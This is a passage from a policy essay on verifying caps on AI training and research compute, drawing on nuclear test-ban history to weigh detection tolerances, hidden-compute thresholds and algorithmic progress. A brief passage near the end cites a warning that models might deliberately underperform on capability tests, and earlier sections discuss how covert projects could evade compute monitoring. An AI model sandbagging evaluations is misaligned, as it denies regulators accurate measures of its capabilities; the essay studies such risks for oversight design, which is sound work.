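Replay suits inference because each reply is a small computation that depends only on the model and the preceding text. A training step depends on all the steps before it, so to re-run one, the verifier needs a saved copy of the entire training state, which takes up terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Cankaya's taps would also have to surround a whole training cluster or record its much faster internal networks.

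This has led to interest in inference-only verification, which would establish that monitored chips run permitted models and do nothing else. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that verification tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, David writes, data centres could go back to serving customers during a pause.

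*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more optimistic about the near term. It lists recomputing outputs as one of several measures, any one of which would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to adapt, if they could adapt at all, unless AI greatly accelerated the research. That exception is serious because AI systems already do part of the leading companies' research.

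In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) supports work on the method but warns against staking most technical and political effort on it. Verifying training would be harder, but it would let some training continue. Under a 15% cap on capabilities research, companies would still be allowed to train models, and safety researchers need to train them too. A monitor that treats all training as a violation can't enforce such a cap by itself.

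A regime could get round this by dividing the chips. The developer with a million H100e might put 850,000 under inference-only verification and use the other 150,000 for any work it liked. The verifier wouldn't have to classify any of the training, because even if all of it improved capabilities, it would fit within the cap. A drawback is that safety research involving training would have to share the same 150,000. The verifier would also have to make sure that nobody moved chips between the two groups.

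Methods for verifying training itself are less developed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose zero-knowledge proofs of the total compute used in training, but earlier zero-knowledge systems handled only inference or light fine-tuning of models with about 13 billion parameters.

Dividing the chips also leaves a gap, because capabilities research includes using models internally. An AI agent that uses one of the 850,000 chips to design experiments is running inference on an approved model, so replay would confirm that the computation was correct and a current sensor would show nothing unusual. Finding such work requires reading the model's output. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors inside the isolated computers could do this for the sampled records, but acknowledges that operators might manipulate the inspectors and that their false-positive rate would have to be low. The inspectors would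 also need a definition of capabilities research that both states accept, and companies and regulators within a single country have not yet agreed on one.

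## The case for treating tolerance as a political judgement

Replay and current sensors could reduce the amount of unexplained computing at a rival's data centres. Two governments would still have to decide how much of it to accept, and how much of their own work to expose in order to reduce it. Writers who draw on the history of arms control think no formula settles this, because the answer depends on what each side fears, what it is willing to reveal and how it would respond to a breach.

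Panda, who wrote *Trust, but P(verify)* with James McKeon, points out that verification between states has no general form, unlike the IAEA's checks within states. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed extremely intrusive inspections, while the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from a distance. The parties to each agreement negotiate their own protocol and judge whether the other side's behaviour is consistent with it. Two states negotiating a compute treaty would therefore have to negotiate the tolerance as well as the cap, and couldn't simply adopt the IAEA's numerical goals. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political, although the available technology has also set limits.

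*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) also links the choice between intrusive and light verification to domestic politics. When leadership changes or unrest make the future uncertain, states that used to rely on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. If this is right, two pairs of governments with identical sensors could reasonably settle on different tolerances.

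Panda and McKeon also warn against designing verification for the worst case. Governments find it harder to stop thinking about worst-case scenarios when a technology's possible consequences are graver, and American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In compute accounting, the earlier goal of catching 50,000 H100e hidden for a month at a developer with a million requires a sigma of at most 1.7% of the total. If one party can imagine a breakthrough on 10,000 H100e and insists on catching that amount, sigma has to be about 0.34%. If nobody can keep accounts that accurate, the talks may collapse, leaving no check on the hiding of even 50,000 H100e.

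Baker recommended building an initial, incomplete system whose gaps the parties could close quickly once they had the political will. That seems sensible if the gaps are tolerable in the meantime. But if 10,000 H100e are enough for a dangerous advance, a treaty that reliably detects only discrepancies of 50,000 or more could give false comfort. Advice to avoid worst-case thinking doesn't help anyone find out whether the gaps are tolerable.

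### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

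Daley is clearly right about the Soviet number. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) said that the United States had reduced its demand from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten, and had hoped the Soviet Union would make a matching move from its earlier offer of two or three. Khrushchev replied that inspection was in general unnecessary and that the offer was solely for the sake of agreement, so the Soviet number was not based on a detection probability.

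The American number had a stronger scientific basis. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963) includes testimony by William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Foster linked the original demand for 12 to 20 inspections to an estimate of about 100 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4.0. By 1962 the estimates had fallen to about 40 and 170. A proportional reduction would have lowered the demand to roughly five to eight inspections based on the magnitude 4.75 estimates, or three to six based on the magnitude 4.0 estimates.

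Romania's delegate, a Soviet ally, said the science was a cover for political aims. His best evidence was that the United States had about three times as many seismic events as the Soviet Union, yet the Americans proposed seven inspections for each. If seven was right for the Soviet Union, the United States should have 21 by the same reasoning. The American delegate replied that the figures were based on the number of doubtful events, not all earthquakes. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why the two countries should have the same quota.

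In private discussions, American officials relied on a probability. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted an estimate of about 60 suspicious events a year. He thought six inspections, or eight to ten, gave a high enough probability "to foreclose a significant test". In the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), Foster estimated 40 or 50 such events and thought intelligence might eliminate as many as half.

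The sampling method used for nuclear containers shows what these quotas could achieve. The figures in the table hold if inspectors choose events at random and recognise every test they visit. The series of six tests in a year is an invented example.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting a single test among 60 events | Chance of visiting at least one of six tests among 60 events | The same, if intelligence leaves 30 events |
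|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 28% | 50% |
| 7 | 12% | 54% | 83% |
| 10 | 17% | 68% | 93% |

In practice, inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, which would raise these figures, and a careful violator would have made its tests look like earthquakes, which would lower them. Either way, someone has to decide whether a single test matters or only a series, and what chance of discovery is enough, before the calculation can be used to choose between three and seven.

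The Americans changed their answer to the first of these. In August 1962 their delegate argued that a single test could often yield valuable information without a series. By March 1963 President Kennedy was asking only for assurance of detecting a series. The revised earthquake estimates don't explain the change, because Foster had already given them to a Senate subcommittee by 2 August 1962, and they don't affect what a weapons designer learns from one explosion. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with the new position. He believed that the Soviets could spread a series over several locations, escape detection and still learn something useful.

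The quota also depended on what counted as an inspection. Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained that the negotiators had no satisfactory answer to "the number of what?" The United States based its figure of seven on the assumption that each inspection would cover an ellipse of 500 square kilometres, down from an earlier 700 to 800. Teams of 20 to 28 people would include 14 technical experts from the other nuclear side, and could search from the air, on the ground and underground. Seven visits to smaller areas by teams without drilling equipment would have been a weaker safeguard. Panda and McKeon describe definitions and mechanics as "really annoying (and critical)", and a compute treaty would have the same difficulty. Agreeing to seven inspections a year would mean little until the parties also agreed whether an inspector may count chips, read job logs or re-run computations.

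These records qualify Daley's account. Experts did much to shape the American range, even though politicians chose the number within it. Daley accepts elsewhere in the essay that technical evidence limits the plausible range, while political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

### A violation large enough to matter

The American standard for arms control accepts that some cheating will go undetected. Verification is "adequate" (later "effective") if it would reveal a violation before it became militarily significant. Kennedy stated the idea for the test ban treaty at a press conference on 6 March 1963, when he promised to insist on assurance that, if any country secretly conducted a series of underground tests, "that series would be detected".

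In the same State Department memorandum, Foster had already told McCone that the largest explosion with no reasonable prospect of detection was one kiloton in granite, two in limestone and 10 to 20 in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. The Soviets could probably get away with one test below those thresholds, or perhaps a few, but not with a "meaningful series". The tolerance therefore covered both the size of each test and, roughly, the number of tests.

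The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, came with a more explicit tolerance. Designers can't predict a weapon's yield exactly, so an honest country might exceed the limit by accident. The understanding, which FAS reproduces, was that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, but would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. A compute treaty could similarly set one threshold for discussing a gap and a higher one for calling it a violation.

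The American government handled its own tolerance badly. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé complained that he had only recently learned that an American ambassador had reached an oral understanding with the Soviets in October 1974 about how to interpret such breaches. His agency then had to work out what the understanding implied and try to clarify it. The wording also specified how many breaches were acceptable but set no numerical limit for "slight", and seismologists can't measure whether a breach was unintended.

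Critics objected to the idea that small violations don't matter. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, with a new intercontinental missile, the SS-25, as a leading example. The foundation's earlier paper, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), said that adequate verification must guard against incremental violations that could together alter the military balance. This applies to compute too, because research results accumulate and a monthly excess too small to matter could matter after a year. The parties would need a limit on the running total as well as on each month's excess.

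The standard also assumes that somebody will respond to a violation. A paper for the Deep Cuts Commission distinguishes minor breaches, such as mistakes by commanders who don't know an agreement in detail, from material breaches that defeat the agreement's purpose. It describes the response to violations as probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. A government that doubts its partners would act on a large violation has reason to demand a lower tolerance, because it would want time to protect itself alone.

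### Declared training runs and the demand for more assurance

Daley tests these ideas on an imagined agreement between the United States and China. For any AI training run above an agreed amount of computation on the chips covered by the agreement, each country would have to declare the run in advance and accept monitoring for it to be legal. The agreement's purpose would be to warn each side of what the other was building, without capping either side's capabilities.

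National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical body would compare narrow reports from those records with chip inventories and other evidence. It could ask for supervised access if something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

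Daley says the case holds only if both sides value warning. A state that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to announce its largest runs, and no tolerance level would persuade it to join. The case also covers less than a cap on capabilities research compute would, since a developer could run thousands of experiments that each stayed below the threshold.

To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. The same information could show a rival how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Daley's central claim is that this sets up a loop:

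1. A state that fears espionage restricts what monitors may see.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage.

AI could speed up the loop because better analysis helps monitors find violations but also lets them infer more from data that seemed harmless. Suppose a verifier asks for daily compute totals instead of monthly ones to notice a hidden run sooner. These would also reveal when a laboratory starts and stops its large experiments. A cautious government would have to consider both what analysts can learn today and what a future AI system might learn from years of stored totals.

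The third step in the argument is that real technical problems can serve political ends. Daley's example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on the rock, the construction and any other traces the work left. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. For compute, the equivalent might be a training run split among dozens of companies. Without showing that anyone could do this, an opponent could describe it as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

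Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from the secrets around it in a way the inspected state can check. The American proposal of March 1963 contained a crude version. The host could exclude a sensitive defence installation from an inspection, but the other side could then cancel the visit without having it count against its quota, and could treat abuse of the exclusion as grounds for leaving the treaty.

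Cankaya's isolated computers, which release only a brief verdict, are a much finer filter. If they worked, a verifier could reduce its doubt without seeing the underlying data, which would weaken the loop at its first step. The loop would remain, though, because the verifier would still receive the hashes, and their volume and timing could show how busy a site was. Daley considers it conjecture whether monitoring of frontier compute can achieve filterability against a hostile state, so the loop is best treated as a plausible danger, with little evidence yet of how strong it would be.

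Daley also wants experts to test claims of evasion before treaty positions harden. They would agree on assumptions about the cheating, disclose their funding, have the results independently replicated and report confidence intervals. A jointly trusted panel could publish its conclusions while keeping sensitive methods secret. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

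### Who sets the number, and whether to state it

This argument still allows for numerical goals. Daley asks how large an undeclared run the regime must detect, with what probability and how quickly, and wants the parties to define a significant breach in advance. On this view, governments have to choose the values because engineers can only tell them what each choice would cost and what it would fail to detect. Supporters of fixed goals could accept most of that. Even the IAEA's 8 kg figure, which began as a technical estimate, remains in use partly because lowering it would start a dispute over budgets.

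The two views differ more on whether every agreement should use the same number. Two states with good intelligence on each other could accept weaker accounts than two states without it. They might also start with a generous tolerance and tighten it as their trust in the equipment grew. A uniform goal rules out such bargains but also makes it harder for a powerful state to negotiate an easy standard for itself.

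Supporters of fixed goals would still object that governments might not exercise their judgement until they have seen the gap. If 20 million hours were missing from a month's account, a government that wanted to preserve the agreement could blame crashed jobs, while one that wanted to leave could allege a secret project on 28,000 H100e. A threshold agreed beforehand would determine whether the gap counts as an alarm. Either government could still argue for a different threshold the next year, but it would have to do so openly.

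A stated number isn't enough if the parties disagree about the measurement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set an explicit limit of 150 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* recounts that Americans still disputed whether Soviet tests had exceeded it, because they had to estimate the yields from signals received thousands of miles away. The US government kept to the limit but declined to ratify the treaty without better verification. A compute agreement should therefore specify both the tolerance and the method for estimating the discrepancy and its error.

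In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) measure how intensive verification is in arms control agreements to look for lessons for AI. Such a measure could help negotiators compare a proposed compute treaty with earlier agreements. They couldn't use it to set the tolerance, because a treaty with many inspections can still leave the most important violation undetected.

Better numbers would also not settle disputes about whether an agreement is worth having. The preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification, written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) suggests that American officials should say so if effective verification is unattainable, and that the country can still pursue the agreement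 if it is in the national interest. For compute, auditors could report the smallest undeclared run they would probably catch, and ministers could then defend their decision to accept or reject that level of risk. A minister who wanted the agreement anyway would have no need to press the auditors for a more favourable estimate.

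## How much hidden research compute would matter

Auditors can calculate the smallest undeclared project they would probably catch, but someone still has to decide how small a project could do harm. The IAEA could base its 8 kg threshold on the plutonium in an early bomb, but compute has no equivalent physical fact. A regime could base its threshold on a single forbidden training run, on how much hidden chips speed up research, or on their effect on a contest between rivals. These approaches give thresholds from under a thousand H100e to nearly a hundred thousand, a much wider range than any choice of detection probability would produce.

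### One forbidden training run

In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size needs about 69 million H100e-hours, or 96,000 H100e running for a month.

If the developer with a million H100e hid such a run within a single month, the monthly balance would probably expose it. The run would need 96,000 H100e, which the balance would detect with 94% probability, assuming a 3% error and a 5% false-alarm rate. That is only slightly above the 88,000 H100e that the balance would detect with 90% probability. If the developer got twice as much useful work from each chip, for instance by using lower-precision arithmetic, it would need only 48,000 H100e, and the chance of detection would fall to just under 50%. Without that gain, it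 could instead spread the run over a year on 8,000 H100e. Even if the monthly errors were independent and partly averaged out, the annual balance would have only a 24% chance of detecting the run.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written at MIRI, sets the limit a hundred times lower. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². A 10²⁴ run takes about 960 H100e for a month, or 0.1% of the developer's chips. If the developer hid one, the monthly balance would raise an alarm 5.3% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is hidden. To catch it reliably, the auditor would have to cut the error from 3% of the total to about 0.03%.

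Rather than rely on totals, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips. Inspectors would initially use this access to establish whether each site is training models or only running them. The proposal would also ban anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days for one of 10²² FLOP.

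The low limit is a deliberate precaution. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. Some well-known models in 2025 were not far above the limit. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Someone less worried about human extinction could accept all of this and still choose a higher limit, because the choice depends on how much risk is acceptable as well as on how models scale.

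A quantity based on one training run suits a rule about training runs, but it is a poor guide for a cap on research compute, because a developer could complete such a run without hiding any compute. Under a 15% cap, the developer's 150,000 permitted H100e could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 19 days.

### How much faster hidden compute makes research

Under a cap, the harm from hidden compute is that research goes faster than the rule intended. Doubling research compute doesn't double the speed, because researchers can't do everything in parallel. A common simplification is that speed rises as compute to some power p, which gives

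gain in speed = (1 + H/A)^p − 1

where H is the hidden research compute and A is the amount the rule allows. Suppose a company at the 15% cap hides another six points of its total compute, which adds 40% to its research compute. With a power of 0.5, its research goes about 18% faster. With 0.7 the gain is 27%, and with 1 it is the full 40%.

Published values for the power mostly lie between 0.5 and 0.7, but none comes from an experiment in which a lab varied its compute and measured the result:

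- Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause agreed between two AI powers, assumes 0.5 without estimating it.
- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That implies a power of 0.51.
- Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. That implies 0.7.

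The estimates differ partly because Parrack compares the research speed of two labs at one moment, while the AI Futures Project's figure covers a whole intelligence explosion. Over that period, extra compute can also train larger models and run more AI researchers, so a higher exponent is plausible.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead relates progress, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, to the growth of compute. It concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length. On this account, a one-off 40% increase in compute would eventually give a company a lead equal to the time compute normally takes to grow by 40%, but it wouldn't permanently speed up the company's progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in the world's stock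 of AI chips of about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the lead would be about 3.4 months.

A regulator can choose the largest acceptable gain in speed and solve the formula for the hidden compute that would produce it. The table gives the results for a developer whose cap allows 150,000 H100e.

| Acceptable gain in research speed | Hidden H100e, power 0.5 | Power 0.7 | Power 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
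| 5% | 15,000 | 11,000 | 7,500 |
| 10% | 31,500 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| 25% | 84,000 | 56,000 | 37,500 |

A monthly balance with a 3% error reliably detects 88,000 H100e of hidden compute, which would speed up research by 26% if research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.5, or by 38% if the power is 0.7. Faster research matters mainly when it lasts, so the annual balance is a fairer test. If monthly errors are independent, the annual balance reliably detects 25,000 H100e, which would speed up research by 8% to 11%. If the error is a constant bias, it does no better than the monthly balance.

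Under a 5% cap, 60,000 hidden H100e would make research 48% faster, even if research speed grows only with compute to the power of 0.5. A regime that lowers its cap should therefore lower its significant quantity too.

### What hidden compute takes from a year's delay

Policymakers may find lost time easier to judge than a gain in speed. They could ask how far hidden compute would shorten the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from a 15% cap starting in January 2027.

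The estimate presumably rests on the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model. ronbodkin (2026), who adapted that model, reports in *AI Takeoff* that its median date for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is July 2027, and that compute in the model grows by about 180% a year regardless of how fast AI progresses.

A rough calculation gives a delay of similar size. Cutting capabilities research from the 66% of compute in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure to 15% divides it by 4.4. Research would then be 2.1 times slower if its speed scales with compute to the power of 0.5, and 2.8 times slower if the power is 0.7. The six months from January to July 2027 would stretch to between 13 and 17 months, a delay of 7 to 11 months. Growth in compute would shorten the delay, and whatever part of the explosion comes after July would lengthen it.

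Growth in compute also limits how long a fixed percentage cut can delay research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a lab starting a year late can follow a full-speed lab's research path with an eighth of its own compute instead of half, because its total compute has quadrupled in the meantime. At that growth rate, cutting compute by a factor of 4.4 delays research by at most about 13 months. If compute grows 180% a year, the same cut delays it by at most about 17 months.

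If the company hides six percentage points and actually uses 21% of its compute for research, then by the simple calculation it cancels 30% to 33% of the delay, or about four months of a one-year delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to test a rule that companies wait 60 days before using each new model for internal research. The resulting delay of 126 days is also about four months, so hiding six points would cancel roughly as much delay as that rule adds.

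A developer with a million H100e would have to hide only 12,000 to 14,000 of them all year to cancel one month of that year. This is probably the most useful of these figures for a domestic cap, because officials can debate whether a month matters without first agreeing on an exponent. The hidden amount is also about half of what the annual balance detects with independent 3% errors.

However, the months may not be equally valuable. The AI Futures Project expects a constant percentage to yield most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. It considers time later in an intelligence explosion more valuable, because the risks are greater then and more capable AI can help with safety. The timing is also uncertain. ronbodkin's version of the model, in which AI learns more slowly how to judge whether research has real value, reaches the same milestone in February 2029.

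### Whether small experiments are enough

All these figures would be too high if researchers could make important discoveries with very little compute. A team can test ideas on small models and later use the ones that work in a large training run. On 960 H100e, it could complete a hundred runs of 10²² operations in a month, each small enough to need no approval under Scher and colleagues' draft. If algorithmic research needs no more compute than that, a significant quantity based on large training runs would fail to account for most of the danger.

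Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which averages to a factor of about 2.5 per year. Experiments at that scale use little compute.

AI labour could also make small clusters more productive. IFP, an American think tank, describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers given a similar time, five to seven days. If models could do the work, a hidden project would need to recruit fewer researchers. It would still need compute to run the models, and success on one problem doesn't show that they can find better training methods for frontier systems.

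Companies' own use of compute suggests the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. Individual experiments may be small, but on the OpenAI estimate, the research programme used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs it led to. A cluster sized for one large run would be far too small to reproduce such a programme.

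Companies might run many experiments of little value when they have the chips. It is also unclear what made up the 90%, which could include large training runs that failed. OpenAI chose to spend that much, and a hidden project under pressure might manage with much less.

The disagreement is over whether results from small models carry over to large ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) obtained opposite results under the two assumptions. In its baseline model, compute and researchers' labour are strong substitutes, so a project short of chips could compensate with more or better thinking. When the model allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they became strong complements, so extra thinking achieved little without more compute. The data were too limited to show which version is right.

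One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected supports the second version. It puts progress in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for frontier models. If the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at large scale, a team with small models would struggle to recognise them. The evidence is mixed, however, because the GPT-2 result shows fast progress on a small model.

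Small projects also seem more significant when they work separately from the legal programme. With a power of 0.5, adding 15,000 H100e to the developer's 150,000 makes its research only 5% faster. A separate team with 15,000 H100e and access to the same models would work at 32% of the legal programme's speed, or 20% with a power of 0.7. It could also ignore every safety requirement. The formula probably overstates such a team's speed, since it assumes that the same power holds over a tenfold difference in compute and that no experiment is too large for the smaller cluster.

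Compute accounting can't solve the problem if small experiments are enough, because no plausible chip count will reliably detect a thousand H100e among a million. Scher and colleagues therefore combine limits on training with legal bans on dangerous research, which they would verify in several other ways. A compute regime could still slow the use of new methods in large models, but Lifland warns that unused improvements would accumulate in the meantime.

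### The advantage over a rival

Two states in a race care more about who is ahead than about the absolute speed of research. They could define the significant quantity as a fixed number of H100e or as a percentage of each side's compute. The choice matters a great deal when one side has many more chips, and Parrack puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one.

Suppose a treaty caps research at 15% of each state's compute, and one state has nine million H100e while another has one million. If the smaller state hides 60,000 H100e and uses them for research, it adds 40% to its research compute. Assuming research speed scales with the square root of compute, its research goes 18% faster. The same number adds only 4.4% to the larger state's research compute and speeds up its research by 2%. If the treaty set one fixed quantity of chips that inspectors must be able to detect, and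 made it strict enough for the smaller state, inspectors would have to find less than 0.7% of the larger state's chips, even though hiding that many would barely affect the race.

A tolerance set as a percentage has the opposite fault, because it favours the larger state. If the treaty tolerated a discrepancy of 6% of each side's total compute, the larger state could hide 540,000 H100e, more than three times the smaller state's entire legal research programme. The smaller state would have good reason to refuse. It would also worry about what the larger state could build with those chips, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less than six days.

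The parties could adopt both a fixed limit and a percentage limit, and apply whichever is lower. The fixed limit would protect against a single dangerous project, and the percentage would protect the balance between the two research programmes. The larger state would have to accept more accurate accounting, which it might do in return for a treaty that preserves its lead.

A state with a large lead might also tolerate more cheating by its rival than one would expect from the percentages. If the smaller state ignored the cap and put half its chips into research, it would have 500,000 H100e against the larger state's legal 1.35 million. Parrack argues on similar grounds that the United States can slow down without falling behind, because it could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. The argument is weaker for a single company, because American compute is split among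 competing labs and one lab's advantage is about 3.5 to one.

Gan measures a lead by the time a rival would need to catch up. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The amount of hidden compute that threatens a lead therefore depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets, which chip counts don't measure.

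If two parties are equally advanced, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. To work out how much hidden compute would matter, the parties would first have to decide how long a lead must be to give lasting power. Even a follower that overtakes a paused leader may not stay ahead. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. As Gan acknowledges, the numbers describe a scenario. They are not estimates of any country's position.

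### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Today, a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 96,000 H100e for a month. The table uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected to show how many H100e would achieve the same result later.

| Annual improvement in algorithms | H100e for a month, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
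| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 64,000 | 43,000 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, frontier models) | 39,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 32,000 | 11,000 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 28,000 | 7,900 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 9,600 | 960 |

If algorithms improve at the fastest estimated rate, two years from now a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would match what takes 10²⁶ today. At the slowest estimated rate, reaching that point would take more than eleven years. A successful cap should slow this progress because it also limits research into better algorithms, but it wouldn't stop discoveries by academics or by countries outside the agreement.

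A faster chip counts as more H100e, but the same number of H100e takes up less space and costs less each year, which makes it easier to hide. The total also grows. If a developer's fleet grows 3.3 times in a year and the accounting error stays at 3%, the smallest hidden amount that auditors can reliably catch rises from 88,000 H100e to 290,000. If algorithms improve threefold over the same year, the smallest hidden amount that matters falls from 96,000 H100e to 32,000. To keep up, auditors would have to reduce their error from just over 3% of the total to about 0.3% by the end of that year, and to about 0.03% a year later.

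A tolerance stated as a percentage is particularly risky in a long agreement because the amount of compute it allows grows with the total. Forethought criticises Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause between the United States and China, because compute would keep growing while software progress stopped. Total compute would increase about a hundredfold by 2033, so a 6% tolerance would then cover six times as much compute as existed at the start. Compute growth also shortens the time the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's example, where compute doubles every six months, that time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of the pause and to 5.7 after two, although neither side has broken the agreement.

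Forethought would prefer to stop building up compute and let software advance slowly. That would keep the smallest detectable amount of hidden compute from growing. But the amount needed to cause harm would continue to fall as algorithms improved, and software is more likely than hardware to leak to a covert project.

The significant quantity could also fall abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate without further growth in compute or staff if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9%, and it has been rising. Hidden compute mostly makes progress happen sooner below that threshold, but above it a hidden project could keep accelerating on the chips it already had, so even a modest head start could grow.

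### How to revise it

The simplest method is for the parties to agree on a schedule in which the quantity falls threefold each year, or by about a quarter every three months. Auditors would then know well in advance how accurate their accounts must become. But estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that any schedule could be badly wrong within two years. If progress were tenfold a year, a threefold schedule would leave the quantity about eleven times too high after two years.

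A regulator could use measurements to correct the schedule. The AI Futures Project would adjust its compute shares using capability tests, and it recommends that some of these be private. It warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform, and suggests briefly training the models on research tasks to expose hidden ability. A regulator could use the same test results to adjust the significant quantity. It could also measure algorithmic progress more directly by having a trusted lab reproduce a fixed level of performance every year with as little compute as possible. If the lab needed a third of the previous year's compute, the significant quantity would fall to a third of its previous value. The lab would have to guard its methods, because they would be valuable to anyone running a covert project.

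Measurements of capability growth can conflict. IFP wants governments to set thresholds for automated research through rigorous analysis, but it notes that Anthropic's tests suggest capabilities began growing faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A regime that used capability growth to adjust how much hidden compute it treats as significant would have had to choose between these findings, so the parties should agree on a test before they see the results.

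The remaining problem is who may change the threshold. Scher and colleagues would let the parties modify thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and would keep the governing council small, at first only the United States and China, so that it can act quickly. If both must approve every change, either can block one, and the threshold could stay fixed for decades, as the IAEA's 8 kg figure has. It would be safer to lower the threshold automatically unless both states agree to suspend the reduction. A state that wanted to keep the old threshold would then have to persuade the other that algorithms had stopped improving.

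## How accurately compute can be counted

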